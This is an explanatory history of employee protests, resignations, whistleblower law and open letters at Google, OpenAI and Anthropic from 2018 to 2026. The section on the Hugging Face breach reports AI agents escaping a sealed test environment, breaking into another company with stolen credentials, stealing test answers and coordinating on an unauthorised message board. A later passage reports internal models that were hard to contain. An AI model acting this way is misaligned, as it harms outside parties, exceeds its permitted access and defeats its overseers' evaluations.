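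## Pressure on an employer at Google and OpenAI

Hinton and Bengio mostly addressed governments. Employees of an AI company can also press the company itself, which needs their work and worries about its reputation. The company can change its conduct without waiting for a law, but it can also reverse the change later. Google's staff won a promise about weapons in 2018, and the company withdrew it in 2025. Former OpenAI employees have had more lasting results, partly because they also took their complaints to legislators and state attorneys general.

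### Google gives up Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help the military find targets. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen had resigned by the middle of May. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

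Greene was explaining the decision to her own staff, so her remark is strong evidence that the protest caused it. Other causes are hard to find, since Google wanted more Pentagon work and no court or regulator was asking it to stop. The petition probably mattered more than the resignations. The resignations kept the story in the news, but a company of about 85,000 people could easily replace a dozen. The protest may have raised from 5 to 60 per cent the chance that Google would let the contract lapse.

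The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google's staff had changed what their employer did but had not stopped the military from using AI to analyse drone footage.

### The weapons pledge

A few days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to pursue weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". These promises were narrower than the petition's demand. Google could arguably have kept Maven under them, because software that analyses footage is not obviously a weapon. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to its principles. Google also warned that the list "may evolve".

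The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump's second inauguration, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, a post about the revised principles, the company cited global competition and said democracies should lead in AI, which is a version of the race argument.

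A year later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 600 employees protested in an open letter on the day the company signed. Under the contract, Google cannot veto how the government uses the models and must adjust their safety filters on request. By May 2026 the letter had about a thousand signatures, from a much larger workforce than Google had in 2018. Management replied that Google "proudly" works with the military.

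In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked current and former staff why they had lost influence. An engineer who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Some staff had never heard of the new contract. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

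Some staff responded by trying to build an organisation that management could not shut down. In May 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). They also wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge. But if they won recognition through the formal legal process, British law would oblige Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays.

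### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including the energy used in training, the prejudices models absorb from their training text, and people's tendency to see understanding in fluent sentences. Google managers said the paper ignored relevant research and told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

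Gebru set conditions for complying, including that Google tell her who had objected. She wrote that if the company refused, they could agree on a date for her to leave. She also complained about her treatment on an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She had threatened to leave, but Google made the final decision and chose the date, so "fired" seems closer to what happened.

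More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, and in February 2021 the company promised to change its procedures for research reviews and senior departures. That same month it fired Mitchell, saying she had copied files out of the company. The paper became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, but Google continued to build them. The protest was not much smaller than the one over Maven, but it achieved far less. In 2018 Google had to give up only one contract, whereas Gebru's supporters challenged its managers' authority over research on a technology central to its business.

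### Why researchers left OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he got his job back within days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Staff who had counted on the board to restrain the company could see that it had failed to do so.

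William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. He later compared the company to the builders of the Titanic and said it was putting new products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April because he no longer expected the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the company's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever did not criticise the company when he left, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power for its research and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team that week. Gretchen Krueger,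 a policy researcher, left the same month and said she shared these concerns. Several others left over the next six months.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all lost trust in OpenAI, but they drew different conclusions. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month and continued the same kind of research, so he had changed employers but not turned against building AI. Kokotajlo and Saunders fully defected and began to campaign for outside rules.

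Eleven days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of its board that included Altman. In September he stepped down from the committee, and it gained the power to delay a model's release. The company had been under pressure since the board crisis and might have created something similar anyway, but the timing suggests that the departures led it to act sooner.

### How OpenAI tied silence to equity

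OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits, and employees were supposed to keep these units once they had vested. But OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. If they did not sign within 60 days, OpenAI could cancel their vested units. It could also exclude them from the occasional sales that were the only practical way to cash in the units. Companies often offer departing staff something extra in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned.

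Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. He said it was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he was free to describe the arrangement, and the news site Vox published the story on 17 May 2024, the same week Leike resigned.

Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained it and carried his signature. By 23 May OpenAI had released nearly all of its former employees from the ban on criticism. It had also told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

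Kokotajlo's refusal was probably decisive. The agreement required signers to keep it secret, so the public couldn't hear much about it until somebody turned down the money. The chance that OpenAI would drop the provision during 2024 might have been 15 per cent without him and 70 per cent with him, although he also needed a reporter who could get the documents.

The episode damaged trust among other staff too. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The accusation could cost Markov money. He had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

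### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The thirteen wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

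They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have earned.
- Current and former employees can report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Employees can discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- A company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

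OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements banned criticism, and said it would not enforce the bans against people with safety concerns. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. No leading company accepted the fourth demand, which would have let employees decide when to break confidentiality.

Saunders took the complaints to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September, alongside Toner and Mitchell. He said AGI might arrive in as little as three years, a forecast that senators could not check. He also told them that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's security and stolen its most advanced models. Only an insider was likely to know such a specific fact about the company.

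### Whistleblower law in California

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the departures made news, so they cannot have prompted it. The bill, which Hinton and Bengio supported, would have regulated the largest AI models and protected employees who reported dangers to the state. OpenAI publicly opposed it in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied in a public letter that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

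In January 2025, Wiener brought back the employee protections in a new bill, SB 53, and later added requirements for companies to publish safety plans. Newsom signed the bill that September. A developer may not use contracts or punishment to keep a covered employee from telling a manager, the state attorney general or the federal government about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

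The protection is narrow. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for restricting who qualifies. The law also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. The "Right to Warn" letter had called for that protection as a last resort.

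The former OpenAI employees failed to save SB 1047, but they probably helped SB 53. Kokotajlo's case gave legislators a simple example of why AI whistleblowers needed protection, and an expert panel that Newsom convened after his veto also recommended protecting them. But Wiener already favoured this, and it was among the least controversial parts of his first bill. The former employees may have raised the chance that California would protect AI whistleblowers by the end of 2025 from 40 to 60 per cent.

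### The federal bill

In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long championed whistleblowers, wrote to OpenAI to ask about its agreements with employees. The following May he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. It has no minimum number of deaths, so it is much broader than California's.

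Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether existing law would have allowed OpenAI to fire that person for it. Grassley's bill would prohibit the firing, provided that the employee had reasonably believed the danger was real. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

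In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so this was the proposal's best chance. By late August neither version had become law.

A good whistleblower law can make an employer show that it would have fired an employee anyway, but employees would still struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

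### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's former employees also joined a dispute over who should control the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable projects but give up control.

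Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, was already suing OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the original mission. He also owned a competitor, xAI. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Markov, asked to submit a brief in his case. They argued that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people like them. Markov called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen", though it promised to put humanity's interests first. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", but the dispute was about whether the nonprofit would control the company.

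Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, writing that it consisted largely of factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she then had to decide. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, a youth campaign group, when the restructuring itself was at issue.

Later in April another group of former employees, together with law professors, AI researchers and nonprofit organisations, wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI had its headquarters, and Delaware, where it was incorporated. Both officials could enforce its charitable purpose. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the signers asked them to demand an explanation from OpenAI and stop the restructuring. They quoted Altman, who had told Congress in 2023 that the existing structure kept the company focused on its mission, and asked why safeguards that were important then had become obstacles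 a year later. They also explained that the public would lose legal protection, because the attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, but only shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and purpose.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

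### Who saved nonprofit control

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit, because OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objections. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since 2024, months before the former employees wrote to her. Musk's suit added legal risk, and his February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets made it harder for OpenAI to put a low value on them. A coalition of California charities had also been lobbying against the plan.

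The former employees could describe what OpenAI had promised its staff, which none of the others knew firsthand. They also made the complaint harder to dismiss as a competitor's grudge. But OpenAI changed its plan only about two weeks after their letter, when its talks with the attorneys general were well under way. The former employees perhaps added five percentage points to the chance of an outcome that was already more likely than not.

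The final terms, which OpenAI and the attorneys general announced on 28 October 2025, preserved some of the old safeguards:

| Safeguard | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Yes | No | Yes; the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security questions |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
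| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | No |

The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Its safety and security committee, which OpenAI set up after the departures of 2024, can stop the release of a model. That power had been a company policy, and the terms made it a commitment to two states. How independently the nonprofit will act is still uncertain, because at first all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board.

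Musk wanted a court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman, according to The Free Press Journal. His case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees whose brief the judge had rejected, testified for Musk's side on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she and two other witnesses that day each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

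On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The trial therefore left the October terms in place without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026), but the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict (Fortune, 2026).

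## Resignations and open letters at the AI labs in 2026

A company can dismiss former employees as bitter or out of date, but this is harder when current employees publicly agree with them, because those employees still see the work and may be risking their jobs. OpenAI's critics in 2024 had little such support, since the current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. In September 2026, two senior researchers at Anthropic backed a departing colleague under their own names, and within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action.

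### Two departures in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes him as saying he saw this in himself and in the company, where people faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

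Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for The New York Times. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* presented the two departures together as a sign that commercial pressure might be outweighing safety. But Hitzig and Sharma described different problems at different companies, so neither confirmed the other's account. Sharma's letter also did not say what Anthropic had done wrong, so his colleagues could hardly have confirmed it either.

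### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

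OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Five weeks later, the independent evaluator METR published findings that revealed the full scale. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to beat the test.

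Sam Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He also said it had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People who worried about losing control of AI could now cite a real event.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, one week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" this research (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

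The letter's signers wanted AI companies to have the option of slowing down later. The main obstacle was trust, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are doing the same, so somebody neutral has to be able to check. The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and it did not define how fast was too fast or mention extinction.

The blogger thezvi, who strongly supported the letter, thought its writers had kept it vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Signers' comments, in a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), suggest that this worked. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

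In that copy, 867 people gave their names and 267 did not. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed, according to a rough count that thezvi quotes. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

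Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Most signers were agreeing with their managers, unlike the Google staff who opposed theirs over Project Maven in 2018. Signing therefore took less courage and is weaker evidence of how strongly each person felt. The letter was more useful for showing rival companies what the others wanted. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China as well as America, know that the rest also want to slow down.

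Some critics thought the letter went too far. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for that reason, but they had no answer for what to do if China refused to join.

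Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it. He added that the engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes the bridge could bring.

### Coxon's resignation

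Coxon signed the July letter, but decided six weeks later that signing was not enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Nicholas Joseph, its head of pretraining, also signed. Joseph wrote that AI models were doing more of the work every month.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which a 27-year-old British researcher announced his resignation on 8 September. He had studied mathematics before joining OpenAI. He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources, and that the people building them believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers used milder words with the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

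Coxon then explained why people at the labs kept building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superintelligence first. He answered this version of the race argument by saying that rushing to make superintelligence safe would be reasonable only if they were extraordinarily confident that there was no better way, and that a private company should not take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.

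He was optimistic that there was a better way. He thought the Hugging Face breach had made an agreement among American companies more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he had not suggested any new legislation. The researcher had named a possible limit, but he did not say who should impose it or how.

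Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Figures for Sharma's letter range from about 1 million in the first two days to more than 7 million altogether. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that more senior researchers had already said much the same as Coxon, and attributes Coxon's larger audience partly to the public having turned against the industry's data centres earlier in the year. In one poll, 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

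Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction could come within a few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

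Hubinger and Marks were in a good position to confirm what people at Anthropic believed. After they spoke, nobody could plausibly say that Coxon had invented the fear. But they could not confirm that the fear was justified. All three had formed their opinions at the same company and from much the same evidence, so their agreement was not independent support for the forecast.

They also did not endorse everything Coxon had said. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

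The fear was not new either. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which a typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The July letter, which Hubinger had signed, referred only to "emerging risks". The wording changed in September, when senior employees publicly used the word "kill" about a technology their own company was building.

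### Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. He had planned to give his reasons later, but Coxon's post prompted him to publish them on 11 September. Benton vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, writing that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone got rich from language models.

Benton thought that even holding AI progress at its current speed could be a win. But companies that agreed to do this together might break competition law, so they would need legal protection as well as political support. He also wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and to report near misses as well as accidents. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety plans, but Benton wanted the plans to meet minimum standards, and he wanted independent assessors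 to check that companies followed them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach had just shown the value of outside checks by establishing how many agents had taken part.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that he wanted them to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant.

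Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main argument. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a product as long as the errors are small enough to recover from. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach as a sign that errors might not stay small.

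OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices. This did not really answer Robinson, who had said that the improvements came after the failures. A week later he told NPR again that the company's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). During that week, Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs.

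Several other people had left OpenAI's safety teams that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People change jobs for many reasons, so their departures do not show that they agreed with Robinson. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for their warnings. Under either account, the dismissals gave the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they said, so their silence would not show that they disagreed with Robinson.

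Broader confirmation came on 24 November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. The employees were now describing how existing models had behaved, which is better evidence than a forecast, but outsiders still could not see the tests.

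### Congress reacts

Legislators were already worried before Coxon resigned. On 3 September the sponsors of several state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the agents' recent hacking "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

Alarm grew suddenly in Washington in the week of Coxon's post. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted an existing bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could operate.

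A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The House also had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of acting quickly.

The following Monday, 14 September, President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance was also cautious and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Over the summer, though, the administration had applied export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and it had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It was willing to intervene case by case, with few published rules, but opposed a law.

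On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The week before, Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach.

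Those who wanted a law disagreed about what it should contain. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, doubted that Congress could pass a law at all, since it had not even passed a budget.

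In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which was law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would add:

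- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

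The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the July letter requested, but the signers wanted an international effort, and the draft would bind only companies subject to American law.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics saw the warnings as marketing, since Anthropic had filed in June for a stock market listing and OpenAI was preparing one. This explanation fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, according to Axios, but a ban on more capable models would presumably have lowered their value. It is also hard to see what Anthropic gained when Hubinger told prospective investors that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

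Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. That would depend on how legislators wrote the rules. Amodei had proposed an agency modelled on the American aviation regulator, with the power to halt a dangerous release. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to comply with such an agency more easily than a new company could. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mainly restrict the leading companies, but it could also preserve their lead. Legislators can therefore take the critics' suspicion seriously without concluding that the danger is made up.

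Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the July letter that the signers' companies "could just stop". That is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs one of those companies, but less fair to the hundreds of engineers who signed, because they do not decide what their employers train. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, by contrast, controlled their own experiments.

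The most damaging criticism was that outsiders could not check what Coxon said. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such general warnings would frighten people and lead to "terrible policy". Even Axios, which urged readers to take the insiders seriously, called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

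Forlini agreed that Coxon should have been more specific, but saw one advantage in his vagueness, which was that other researchers might also feel able to speak without producing documents. That could bring more people forward without giving legislators anything more to act on. William Saunders's 2024 testimony about OpenAI's weak security had been more useful, because senators could ask the company whether it was true.

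### Coxon, the breach and the elections

The Hugging Face breach explains much of what happened in 2026. The July letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited it as their reason for wanting a vote. The state legislators had called it a warning shot five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have prompted that statement. The two senators might well have written their letter without him.

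Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post, although they had known about the breach for seven weeks. The breach therefore does not explain the timing of their alarm, and neither do the executives' warnings. Amodei had signed the July letter, and OpenAI's leaders had spoken of the danger just days before Coxon did, but neither warning caused a comparable reaction. The executives probably made Coxon's claims easier to believe, because he said bluntly what they had already partly said.

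Hubinger and Marks replied so quickly that nobody can separate the effect of their replies from that of his post. Anthropic could have treated the post alone as one young researcher's opinion after four months at the company, but the replies meant that legislators were also hearing from people who ran its safety research.

Coxon and his colleagues may have raised the chance of such alarm in Congress by the end of September from 25 to 80 per cent. Most of that effect depended on the breach. Without the breach and the anger over data centres, the same post might have had no more influence than Leike's did in 2024.

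The letter and the resignations had less effect on what the companies did. Nolan attributes the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the July letter, but Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause. OpenAI started training its much more powerful model a month after the letter appeared.

The insiders' warnings have had even less effect so far on formal rules. Before November, the Republican leaders who controlled the timetable did not want a vote, and 150 million views did not change that. The elections removed those leaders, but the insiders deserve little credit for the result if few people voted on the basis of AI. Their warnings may still help legislators who want a strong bill to win over colleagues in 2027. As a rough guess, the warnings raised the chance of a binding federal law on frontier AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 30 per cent.
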